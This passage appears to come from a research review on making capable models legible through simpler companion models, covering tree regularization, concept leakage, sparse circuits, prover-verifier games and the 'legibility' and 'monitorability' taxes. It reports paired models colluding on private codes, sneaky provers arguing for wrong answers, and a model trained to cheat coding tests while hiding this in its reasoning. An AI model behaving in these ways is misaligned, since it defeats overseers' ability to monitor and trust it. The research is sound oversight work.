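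OpenAI's *Interpretable machine learning through teaching* (2018), a plain-language account of the work, uses the word "collude" for what jointly trained pairs do. Starting with a sensible student isn't enough to prevent this. Milli and colleagues tried training the student on random examples first and then training both networks together, but the result was no easier to interpret than joint training from the beginning. The student's ordinary understanding constrained the teacher only while the student couldn't change. This is probably the most useful finding here for companion training, though it appears in a footnote.

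In one human test, each concept was a group of lines whose lengths clustered around two values. For each of ten concepts, 60 people saw two example lines and then rated five test lines. An answer counted as correct only if all five ratings were on the correct side of the scale. People got 18% right with the staged teacher's examples and 8% with random ones. Many seem to have assumed that lengths between the two examples also belonged to the concept. In the other test, 80 people sorted images by concepts such as "red". They were right 76% of the time with the teacher's examples and 71% with random ones. Guessing would give about 50%. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

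These gains are modest, and they are relative to random examples. No one in the study learned from a jointly trained teacher, so the evidence that joint training produces worse examples for people depends on the researchers' own idea of a good example. Two points outside a rectangle probably wouldn't have taught people much, but the experiment didn't test this. The teacher was also given the concept and had no problem to solve, so the change was in its strategy for communicating.

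### Rewarding explanations that teach

With language models, the teacher's examples are written reasoning, and a strong model's reasoning isn't necessarily good teaching material. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small models often learned more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from a 72-billion-parameter one.

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a teacher directly for the job. It receives a problem together with the correct solution and has to write an explanation that connects the two. A frozen student model then reads the explanation, and the reward is roughly

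reward = understanding − λ × surprise

Understanding is the average log-probability that the student gives to the correct solution after reading the explanation. Surprise is the average divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions for each word of the explanation. The teacher has seen the solution, while the student has seen only the problem and the explanation so far. Each term also gives a little extra weight to its worst word, so that a lot of easy text can't offset one big leap. The researchers set λ at 3.

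One of their problems asks for the range of x⁴ + 4x² + 4 when x is zero or more. If the explanation only states that the range is 4 and above, the student becomes nearly certain of the solution, so understanding is high. But the student could not easily have predicted that statement from the problem alone, so surprise is high too. An explanation that substitutes x = 0 to get 4, then adds that the other terms only grow as x increases, should produce high understanding and low surprise.

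Without the surprise term, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, and models trained on its explanations averaged 34.1% on three benchmarks, down from 39.2% before training. When the teacher was trained with the full reward, they averaged 49.5%. Models trained on the same problems with edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which is many times larger than the 7-billion-parameter teacher, averaged 46.6%. The teacher's explanations also helped a 32-billion-parameter student, which is unusual for text adapted to a small model.

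So rewarding the teacher only for being useful to a frozen student rewarded giving the answer away. To prevent this, the researchers required each step to be one the student might have taken itself. The teacher is still retelling a solution it has before it starts writing, so the reward can't show how it would have solved the problem. The researchers measured students' scores and didn't test human readers. Cetin and colleagues suggest training teacher and student together but didn't try it. The experiments of Milli and colleagues give a reason to be careful with joint training, because the student's expectations keep the explanations ordinary, and training the student would start to change those expectations.

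Two studies from October 2026 differ in how much they constrain the teacher's own method. In *Sherpa* (2026), the teacher first solves the problem in private, then tutors a student in conversation and earns reward for the student's improvement. The student sees only the instructions. The reward also updates the teacher's private reasoning, so training could change it, but nothing requires that reasoning to resemble the lesson. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), the teacher has to continue from the student's half-finished reasoning and earns reward for a correct final answer. It then stays frozen while the student learns from it. This setup constrains the teacher's method more because the teacher can't restart from the original problem, although it can presumably still abandon the student's approach halfway.

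### Language models that train together

Few recent studies train a large and a small language model at the same time. *A Structure-Agnostic Co-Tuning Framework for LLMs and SLMs in Cloud-Edge Systems* (2025) trains a large model on a server alongside small ones on people's devices. The models exchange knowledge through small intermediary models. The study aimed for better task performance and low communication overhead, and reports both. It does not show whether the large model's reasoning became easier to follow.

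*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) also found that weak models can improve stronger ones. Small and undertrained teachers improved larger language models during pretraining when the weight on imitation was well chosen. In this study, the influence runs only from the weak model to the strong one.

Written feedback is riskier. In *Be My Tutor*, Byeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) paired 8-billion-parameter models that were strong in different sciences. Each model commented on its partner's answers, and each was then trained to answer as it would have after seeing its partner's comments. Every model improved in both of its pair's subjects. For instance, the model that was best at materials science went from 65.1% to 70.5% in that subject and from 48.1% to 55.3% in physics.

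The method depends on a filter that stops a model from giving comments if it is too far behind the other. Before each round, the researchers calculate how far the model trails the better score in each subject, as a fraction of that score, and the model fails if the fractions add up to more than 0.2. They had found that comments from models that fail this test turned correct answers into wrong ones 2.4 times as often as comments from models that pass. A typical legible companion would fail, since trailing the capable model by 20% in both subjects would give it a total of 0.4. Advice from a weak companion can make the capable model worse, whereas the capable model is free to ignore the opinions of a companion that only judges or continues the work.

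Too much agreement can also do harm. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the teacher gets information the student lacks. In some runs that trained only the teacher, its predictions became almost identical to the student's early on, and the paper attributes the teacher's poor results to this. Training both roles together avoided the failures of training either alone.

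### Which designs moved the stronger model?

Mutual learning changed the stronger network, making it more accurate when used alone. But the Wide ResNet reached 80.28% accuracy whether its partner was the small MobileNet or a second Wide ResNet. If the smaller network had been leading it to a simpler method, the two partners would probably have had different effects. The gain more likely came from learning another network's probabilities for the unlikely categories. Codistillation made the outputs of equal copies more similar, but there was no sign that it led to a simpler method either.

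The best evidence of a change inside the stronger model comes from the student branches of Park and colleagues, whose errors directly updated its intermediate layers. Those layers shifted towards features that a small network could use, but nobody has shown that people could use them. In the experiments of Milli and colleagues, joint training only led the two models to agree on a code that worked for that pair. Training the student first and then freezing it produced a strategy that people could follow, and this is the only design here that has been tested with people.

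That favours a companion that learns ordinary human conventions first and stays fixed while the capable model trains. Nobody has shown that this order changes how a model solves problems, rather than just how it explains them, because the teachers in both the 2017 experiments and those of Cetin and colleagues already had the answer.

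## What happens when the companion is simple enough to read?

In most of the experiments so far, the companion was another neural network, so people could judge it only by its output. A decision tree is easier to inspect. It is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's blood oxygen is below a certain level, and the answers lead to a prediction that a person can work out by hand. If a tree imitates the capable model during training, the two also have little room for a private code, because every question in the tree is about a named measurement.

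### Penalising the size of a decision tree

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, trained networks so that small trees could imitate them. Other researchers had already fitted trees to finished networks, but that leaves the network as it is. Tree regularization adds the size of the tree to the network's loss:

1. Run the network on a set of training examples and record its yes-or-no predictions.
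2. Fit a decision tree to those predictions, and remove branches that don't help on other examples.
3. Count the questions that the tree needs for each example, and take the average. This is the average path length.
4. Add the average path length, multiplied by a weight λ, to the network's loss.

If 60% of patients need one question and 40% need three, the average path length is 1.8. Wu and colleagues preferred this measure to counting every question in the tree, because a long branch for a few unusual patients adds little to the average.

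The last step needs an extra device. Training works out how the loss responds to a tiny change in each weight, but a tiny change usually leaves the tree exactly as it was and occasionally makes it jump. The researchers therefore trained a small second network to estimate the path length directly from the main network's weights. It learns from 50 to 100 sets of weights whose true path lengths they have calculated. Some come from recent stages of training, and others from random settings or from separate runs without the penalty. Old examples become less relevant as the main network changes, so the researchers retrain the estimator at regular intervals. The main network then minimises

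loss = prediction error + λ × estimated path length

The tree depends only on the network's inputs and predictions, so the penalty constrains the input-output function and leaves the hidden layers free.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on artificial sequences, hospital records of patients with sepsis or HIV, and recordings of speech. The table gives each model's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average path length is in brackets, and for sepsis and HIV it is summed over all the outcomes the model predicts.

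| Task | No tree penalty | Moderate penalty | Strong penalty | Decision tree alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sequences | 0.93 (37) | 0.94 (22) | 0.91 (9) | 0.92 (29) |
| Sepsis: need for ventilation | 0.88 (94) | 0.88 (61) | 0.83 (48) | 0.85 (76) |
| HIV: death | 0.82 (67) | 0.82 (50) | 0.76 (24) | 0.76 (62) |
| Speech: sounds such as "b" or "g" | 0.96 (69) | 0.93 (47) | 0.90 (28) | 0.87 (59) |

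The moderate penalty shortened the paths by a quarter to two fifths, and only the speech network became noticeably less accurate. The strong penalty reduced accuracy on every task. Even so, the speech network was still more accurate than a decision tree trained directly on the data, and the tree that imitated it needed half as many questions. With an even larger λ, the sepsis network did no better than guessing.

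The scores in the first three columns belong to the networks, which the trees only approximate. Tree and network agreed on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the outcome being predicted, so a doctor who works through the tree will sometimes get a different answer from the network's. High agreement can also mean little. If a network predicts survival for 90% of patients, a tree with no questions that always predicts survival will match it 90% of the time.

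The trees were still informative. A sepsis specialist found the ventilation tree sensible because it relied on measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk of death and some with organ failure a low one. These odd predictions, which an accuracy score would not have shown, led the researchers to ask what the records had left out.

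In one variant, the penalty shifted more of the prediction to a component that people can read. Wu and colleagues combined the network with a hidden Markov model, which sorts each moment of a sequence into one of a few states that a person can inspect. The network only corrects the Markov model's predictions, and the tree penalty applies to those corrections. On the artificial sequences, a Markov model with five states scored 0.936 alone. With a fairly strong penalty, the pair scored 0.954, and the tree for the network's corrections averaged only 1.9 questions. Under the strongest penalty, the tree had no questions and the pair's score matched the Markov model's to five decimal places, so the network had apparently stopped contributing. The penalty changed how the combined system gets its answers, and the change was visible because the Markov model was readable from the start.

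### A simple model for each input

One small tree may summarize a whole task poorly. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) therefore allows a separate tree for each of several contexts that people define in advance. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2019) uses a new simple model for every input.

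The paper's example is Bob, whose loan application a machine learning system has turned down. He needs to know how the decision would change if his own circumstances did, rather than how the system treats every customer. For each training example, the method picks random points nearby, runs the network on them and fits a linear model to the results. It then adds the average squared difference between the linear model's outputs and the network's to the loss as a penalty. Suppose the network gives three evenly spaced incomes scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. The best-fitting line is flat at 0.3, so the penalty is 0.02. If the scores were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a line would fit them exactly and the penalty would be zero.

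On seven standard prediction tasks and a medical one, the local explanations became at least 25% more faithful to the network, and accuracy rose slightly. For images, where a change to one pixel means little to a person, Plumb and colleagues penalise the network if its output varies much between nearby points. They also derive a bound on how much worse the lines can fit on new examples. The penalty constrains the network's behaviour near each input, so Bob's line may differ from the next applicant's, and the lines need not combine into a rule that anyone could read.

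Guang-He Lee and colleagues proposed a similar method in the same year and described it as a game. A simple model fits the predictor as closely as it can around one example, and the predictor adjusts to make the fit easier. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) classes this as a cooperative game with a separate interpreter for each example. The method again constrains only the predictor's local behaviour. Both players are rewarded for a close fit, so neither is rewarded for finding a place where the simple model misleads, unlike the sneaky prover in a prover-verifier game.

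### A companion that reads the hidden layers

Parekh and colleagues connect their interpreter to the inside of an image classifier. It takes the output of several hidden layers and computes a short list of attributes, each of which can be more or less active. A weighted sum of the attributes then gives the interpreter's own prediction. Four pressures shape it:

- Its prediction should match the classifier's.
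- Only a few attributes should be active for any one image.
- Different images should activate different attributes.
- Another small network should be able to rebuild the image from the attributes.

The classifier and interpreter train together, so the interpreter's errors also change the hidden layers it reads. Similarly, Park and colleagues train their teacher with student branches, whose errors change the teacher. Parekh and colleagues report little loss of accuracy on four image datasets.

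This constrains the hidden layers themselves, though loosely. A network of about three layers sits between them and the attributes, so the classifier only has to hold the information in a form this network can extract. The attributes also have no names, so people have to work out from pictures what each one responds to.

### Concept scores that carry extra information

In a concept bottleneck model, one part scores a list of concepts that people have chosen in advance, such as "striped" or "has a curved beak", and another part predicts the answer from those scores alone. No other information about the input should affect the prediction.

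A concept score can carry more information than its label describes. Suppose two species of bird both have curved beaks, and no concept on the list distinguishes them. If the part of the model that scores concepts trains together with the part that predicts the answer, it can learn to give one species 0.91 for "curved beak" and the other 0.97. A person would read both scores as a confident yes, but the part that predicts the answer can use the difference to identify the species. Researchers call this concept leakage.

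Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 and found that the obvious fixes didn't fully prevent it. One such fix, rounding every score to yes or no, would remove the code in the example, but a model with many spare concepts could encode information in their pattern of yeses and noes instead. So a concept model can agree with the capable model and label every concept correctly, yet still mislead people about why it reached an answer.

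### Passing a correction back to the network

People can edit a concept model by hand, which raises the possibility of using it to repair a network they can't read. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, do this automatically with a method called CBM-HNMU. It starts from an image classifier that has finished its ordinary training:

1. Find the classes that the classifier most often confuses, such as certain flowers.
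2. Extract visual patterns from one of its hidden layers, and use an image-and-text model to score how well they match short phrases written by ChatGPT.
3. Train a simple concept model to predict the classifier's outputs for the confused classes from those scores.
4. Find the concepts that do most to push the concept model towards wrong answers, and set their weights to zero.
5. Train the classifier to match the corrected concept model on the confused classes, and to match its own earlier predictions on all the others.

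In the last step, the simple model teaches the complex one, which reverses the usual roles in distillation. Accuracy rose for all the classifiers tested. The average gain was about one percentage point, and the largest was from 80.92% to 83.56%.

Choosing the right concepts to remove accounts for only part of that gain. When the researchers removed concepts at random, with two classifiers on three sets of images, accuracy rose by an average of 0.30 points over the original classifiers, compared with 0.72 points for the chosen concepts. The final step trains on validation images that the original classifier never trained on, which may explain why even random removal helped.

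One example suggests a change in what the classifier relied on. Before the correction, it mistook a sword lily for a bougainvillea, and the phrase "prominent spadix in the center of the flower" scored 0.11. Afterwards the phrase scored 0.05, and the related pattern in the hidden layer had less influence on the answer. But neither plant has a spadix, the fleshy spike found in arum lilies, so the phrase evidently matched something else in the middle of the flower. Xiong and colleagues did not measure leakage, so the scores may also have carried information unrelated to the phrases.

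The method works best for repairing only some classes. When the researchers applied it to every class at once, the concept model approximated the classifier much less accurately and the gains shrank.

### Sparse networks and bridges

A decision tree or a list of concepts is far too small to imitate a language model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead made the language model itself easier to read. In an ordinary, dense network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. The researchers trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

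They then looked for circuits, small sets of connected parts that can do a task without the rest of the model. To find one, they switched off as many parts as possible by fixing them at their average values. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and its circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects any quotation mark, another distinguishes single marks from double, and an attention step, which copies information between positions in the text, carries the type of mark to the end.

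Reading a circuit can also reveal a weakness. A sparse model chose whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Very long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

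A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an equally able dense one, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model to act as a readable counterpart of a dense one. Between the two, at each layer, they placed a bridge, a pair of simple translators that convert the internal activity of one model into that of the other. Besides predicting text, training asks for three things:

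- The translators should turn each model's activity into a close match for the other's.
- If a run starts in the dense model and crosses to the sparse one partway, the output should match the dense model's.
- If a run starts in the sparse model and crosses to the dense one, the output should match the dense model's too.

A model that reached the same answers by another route would fail these tests, because the other model couldn't use its intermediate results. In this respect, bridges resemble a handoff inside the network, and they are a much stricter requirement than fitting a tree to the outputs.

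The dense model had already finished training, and only the sparse model and the bridges changed to fit it, so the experiment describes a capable model's strategy without influencing it. The description was accurate enough for the researchers to use it to change the dense model's output. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed that change through the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind of mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. In principle, the same losses could also update the dense model, which would make the sparse model its companion in training.

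OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) names extracting circuits from existing dense models as one way forward. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, do this by splitting a trained model's weight matrix into two sparse matrices whose product is close to the original. Each unit between the two matrices has only a few connections in and out. The method worked on single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters and, after some fine-tuning, on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of the much smaller GPT-2 Small. It is also meant to reproduce the original model's behaviour, whatever strategy produces that behaviour.

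Other follow-ups support the claim that sparse models are easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reports that it is still hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

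A readable circuit may also be wrong. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results on small models trained on simple stories, then shows how the search for circuits can mislead. In one test, a model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The examples used to find the circuit always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by producing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the circuits did something like this and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it must have used a better method.

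The search even found a circuit of about 30 parts for a nonsense task, in which male names called for the word "is" and female names for "when". The real pronoun task needed about ten parts. These results count against the circuit search method but leave open whether sparse training is a good idea. The replication switched parts off by setting them to zero, while the original study set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

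### The same function by another route

A tree can match a network's outputs perfectly even if the network works nothing like a tree. For example, a rule might give 1 when two switches, a and b, are both on, and 0 otherwise. A tree checks switch a and, if it is on, checks switch b. A network can calculate max(0, a + b − 1), where each switch counts as 1 when on and 0 when off. It adds both switches every time and never branches. Many other settings of its weights would give the same results, including some that spread the sum over hundreds of neurons. The tree's path length is the same for all of them, so tree regularization doesn't favor any one of them.

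Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tried something close to this with a language model. They trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only eight neurons in each feed-forward layer to be active at a time. Most of its neurons came to respond to something recognisable, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. The researchers then trained a dense layer to reproduce what a sparse one did. Each dense neuron mixed the work of about 150 sparse ones, so the dense layer was hard to read even though it had learned from one that people could read. Some mixing was probably unavoidable, because the dense layer had fewer neurons.

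The simple model can also give a false picture of the complex one. Researchers often study language models through cross-layer transcoders, which are readable replacements for some of a model's layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small logic problem with a known solution to show that these replacements can turn a calculation with several dependent steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts that produces the same behaviour.

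A tree that closely fits a network is still useful for predicting the network's answers. If the two agree on 90% of 1,000 fresh cases, a person using the tree to predict the network's answers on similar cases can expect to be right 90% of the time, give or take two points. This holds however the network works inside. It doesn't hold for cases unlike those tested, and even on similar cases the 90% is only an average. If the tree doesn't use a patient's postcode, for example, the network's answer could still depend on the postcode in every case where the two disagree. Likewise, a network that behaves badly in one case in a thousand can agree with a harmless tree 99.9% of the time.

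## How much accuracy does legibility cost?

With a strong enough penalty, networks trained to suit a small decision tree became less accurate on every task. Language models can similarly lose accuracy when they are trained to satisfy a companion, a loss called the legibility tax.

The amount of accuracy a model loses is also weak evidence about its strategy. Accuracy can fall because the model gave up an effective method that its companion couldn't follow, or just because the extra goal made training harder. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may have found a legible method that works equally well, or it may have kept its old method and changed only what it writes.

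### Counting the tax

The term "legibility tax" goes back to Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which defines an alignment tax as any additional cost of aligning an AI system. Leike distinguished between lost performance, development expense, and delays before release. The essay doesn't mention legibility, but Kirchner and colleagues, including Leike, cited it two years later when they called the accuracy gap in their experiment a legibility tax.

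If A is the accuracy of a model trained only for correctness, and L is the accuracy of the legible model, then

tax in points = A − L

tax as a share of the baseline = (A − L) / A

Both figures are useful because a ten-point loss is an eighth of an 80% baseline but half of a 20% baseline.

Leike also suggests counting the tax in computing power, as the extra amount a developer has to spend on running the aligned model to get the lost performance back. If the model needs two attempts at every task instead of one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts at a tenth of the tasks, the tax is 30%, because three of the four are extra. (The essay gives 40%, which counts the first attempt as well.)

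### Two prover-verifier games

Kim and Lee put the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' models at about 80% after training for correctness alone and about 60% after the prover-verifier game. That is a drop of about 20 points, or a quarter of the baseline, and it means the legible model gets about twice as many questions wrong.

In Kim and Lee's replication, the model trained for correctness scored 57.0% and the one trained in the game scored 22.3%. The difference is 34.7 points, or about three fifths of the correctness-trained model's score. Kim and Lee tested each model on 1,024 questions, so the sampling error is about 1.5 points per score, too small to explain the difference.

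Neither game made its model worse than it was at the start, so most of the tax is improvement that the games didn't produce. Kim and Lee's model scored 9.6% before any training. The game added 12.7 points, while ordinary training added 47.4.

The lost accuracy can be roughly converted into extra computing power if every attempt has the same chance of success and someone can always pick out a correct solution. At 60% accuracy, two attempts would include a correct one 84% of the time, so doubling the computing power would more than make up for the loss in the first experiment. At 22.3%, three attempts would reach only 53% and four would reach 64%, so making up for the second loss would take four times the computing power. Real models tend to fail repeatedly on the same questions, and more attempts don't help with a question the model never gets right. But checkable solutions should make it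 easier to pick the correct attempt. Kirchner and colleagues found that their verifier got better at this over the rounds, when choosing from equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

### Why these figures may be too high

In both games, the model could work in writing only in the text that the verifier read. The correctness-only model solved each question several times, which may help to catch mistakes, but a prover rewarded for one clear solution can't easily do that. Kirchner and colleagues accept that their estimate of the trade-off "may be overly pessimistic" for this reason. Kim and Lee likewise say that the lack of any reasoning before the proof could have been a main cause of the legibility tax in their replication.

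Some of the accuracy loss may be unrelated to legibility. The prover also had to learn the sneaky role with the same weights, while the baseline model only had to answer correctly. In the replication, reinforcement learning adjusted only a very small add-on to the model's weights, which left little capacity for learning two opposing roles. The replication also ended in round four, and Kirchner and colleagues had seen accuracy improve in later rounds.

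The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the baseline. Training for correctness alone makes solutions less legible as it goes on, so a developer could stop it early and keep a model that is somewhat less accurate but whose solutions are easier to follow. The game's loss of accuracy would be smaller compared with that model. Kirchner and colleagues considered this baseline but knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

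Both experiments used grade-school mathematics, and the replication used a 7-billion-parameter model that could barely do it at first. It might be easier to train a larger model to be both clear and correct. But harder problems could also increase the loss of accuracy, because small verifiers might be unable to check a model's best method for solving them. However, tandem training barely reduced solo accuracy on competition problems, though it started from a model that was already easy to work with.

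### Leaving the solver alone

Kim and Lee avoid the tax by splitting the prover's work between two models, in what they call a decoupled prover-verifier game:

1. A solver trains for correctness alone. It then stays fixed and writes 16 solutions to each training problem.
2. A translator, which starts from the same original model as the solver, receives a problem and one of these solutions. In its faithful role, it has to rewrite the solution clearly and keep the solver's answer.
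3. In its sneaky role, the translator also receives the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one.
4. The translator and a smaller verifier then train in turns for eight rounds, as in the ordinary game. Translations from recent rounds count most in the verifier's training.
5. In each round, the translator gets a fixed penalty for leaving its role, and otherwise its reward depends on the verifier's score.

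The faithful translations were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver, a difference of about one question in the whole test. The translation gave the same answer as the solver in 99.8% of cases, but high agreement is expected because the translator is given the solver's answer and instructed to end with it.

The solver is still wrong on 43% of questions, and a faithful translator then has to write a clear argument for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that both roles are then trying to trick the verifier. Their reward partly discourages this. When the solver is wrong, a translation that the verifier rates below average earns −2. One rated one standard deviation above average earns −1, and higher ratings earn less. But with the four translations per group that they used, even the most convincing one earns more than −2, so training still favours a wrong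 argument that is a little more convincing than average.

A translation can match the solver's answer and still omit a step of its reasoning, as one sample problem shows. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, then adds 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes down the 42, does the multiplication, and gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A reader can tell which answer is right only by working out the missing step. The faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured, but this one left out the addition even though the translator was instructed to leave no logical gaps.

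Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, so nobody knows whether the translations are easier to check than the solver's own text. They prove that if the verifier commits first, the game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and writes checkable solutions. Like the theorem for the original game, theirs doesn't guarantee that training will reach this equilibrium.

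The tax disappears only because the solver and its strategy stay unchanged. "Faithful" means only that the translator's answer matches the solver's. The translator is also instructed to keep the reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does, so a translator that invented a different argument for 168 would count as perfectly faithful. The method also trades part of the accuracy loss for extra computation. If a translation is as long as the original solution, writing it with a model of the same size roughly doubles the computation per answer.

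### Do more accurate models write less useful reasoning?

Another way to check whether legibility lowers accuracy is to compare models that are already trained. Roytburg and colleagues did this with a measure called transfer utility, how often a weaker model reaches the right answer when it sees only the first part of a stronger model's reasoning. They cut each piece of reasoning at many points, gave the weaker model everything before the cut, and averaged its results over the cuts. If the weaker model fails after seeing 20% and 40% of the reasoning but succeeds after seeing 60%, 80% and 100%, the score for that problem is 0.6.

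The researchers collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning, one from each of 12 open models on each of 7,033 problems in mathematics, science and logic. They measured transfer on problems that all the strong models had solved, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves out the hardest questions. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, and −0.37 after they controlled for the length of the reasoning. The table shows some of the models, each ranked from 1 to 12.

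| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy rank | Transfer utility rank | Brevity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 | 12 |

The most accurate model ranked second to last for transfer utility, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, and the model ranked last was only average in accuracy. Across the 12 models, the published overall ranks for accuracy and transfer utility have a correlation of only about −0.17. With so few models, even a correlation of −0.39 would be weak evidence of a general rule.

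Length seems to matter more. Models that wrote more tended to score higher for transfer utility (a correlation of 0.68), and the top three all wrote at great length. Useful reasoning may simply take more words, and therefore more computing power. The ranking stayed much the same when the researchers left out every excerpt that already contained the answer, which suggests that longer reasoning doesn't score higher just because it reveals the answer early.

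Transfer utility is also somewhat related to how well a small model can check solutions. Roytburg and colleagues had a small model judge whether complete solutions were correct. In mathematics, the errors it flagged were more often real when the solution came from a model with high transfer utility (a correlation of 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones). Its F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct, fell from 0.83 on planted errors to 0.47 on natural ones for GPT-OSS-120B's solutions, but only from 0.90 to 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1's. On science questions, the connection disappeared after an adjustment for length, probably because the small model lacked the scientific knowledge to check the facts.

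These comparisons can't show what would have happened to GPT-OSS-120B if OpenAI had also trained it for legibility, because they don't test any training method and the 12 models differ in size, data and developer. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the pattern may exist only because nobody has tried to improve accuracy and legibility at once. They also tested three open reward models, which developers use to score outputs during training, and found that the scores had almost no relationship with transfer utility once they removed differences in accuracy.

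### The monitorability tax

A related tradeoff concerns monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it has cheated or relied on a hint. Monitorability differs from legibility because the monitor may be a strong model, which may be able to make these predictions from reasoning too messy for a person to check line by line.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured the trade-off between capability and monitorability in a family of models whose initial training differed in computing power by a factor of about a hundred. Every model then had reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran each model with many different amounts of reasoning and compared monitorability at equal capability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned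 briefly, and was easier to monitor.

A developer who runs a large model with little reasoning can therefore use extra computing power in two ways. They can let the same model reason for longer, which gives the greater gain in capability, or switch to a smaller model and have it reason for much longer, which gives up a little capability for a lot more monitorability. OpenAI calls both the small loss in capability and the additional computing power a "monitorability tax."

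Using a smaller model influences strategy differently from rewarding a model for pleasing a reader. A smaller model can do less computation for each word, so it has to do more of its work in writing. For this reason, OpenAI expects larger models to be harder to monitor at the same level of capability. The evidence is limited, since the researchers trained each model only once and the middle-sized one didn't fit the trend well. They also didn't account for the extra time spent waiting for longer writing, and they tested capability only on tasks similar to those in training.

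Monitorability scores need adjusting before models with different abilities can be compared. A common test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint affected the answer. But *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the model may have given the same answer without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore divides the share of successes that the monitor flags by the smallest share that the hint must have caused. If a model succeeds 60% of the time without a hint and 80% with one, at least a quarter of its successes with the hint depend on the hint. If the monitor flags a fifth of those successes with the hint, the score is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. Without the adjustment, the score would be 0.2, which would make the model look far harder to monitor than it is.

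Bakker and Anwar measured how restoring lost monitorability affects reasoning length and accuracy. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason in fewer words. On graduate-level science questions, an AI judge's rating of the reasoning fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then trained the model with their reward for informative reasoning, which recovered 56% of that drop and kept 80% of the reduction in length. Accuracy held or improved on two other sets of questions.

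The trade-off was worse on AIME, where the training recovered 24% of the lost accuracy but gave up 27.5% of the reduction in length. Shortening the reasoning less initially might have worked as well. Rewarding longer reasoning was also competitive with the paper's method in this experiment, so the model may mostly have needed to write more.

Training for legibility can even increase accuracy. In another of Bakker and Anwar's experiments, a small model had learned to pass visible programming tests by cheating and to write reasoning that hid this. Only 11% of its programs worked. After training for informative reasoning, 49% did, and a monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheats, compared with 1% of cheats before. The researchers then swapped reasoning between the old and new models and found that most of the improvement came from the reasoning, which the old model could already turn into working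 programs. This is unusually direct evidence that the model switched to an honest method it could already use. However, the researchers had deliberately made the starting model deceptive, so it had a lot of accuracy to regain.

In other studies, the relationship between capability and monitorability is inconsistent. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that they rose together in mathematics for one small model. For another model, they moved in opposite directions in mathematics but together in coding. *Learning to Be Monitored* found that the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning depends strongly on the mix of training data. There is probably no fixed tradeoff between accuracy and readable reasoning.

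### How large a tax is affordable?

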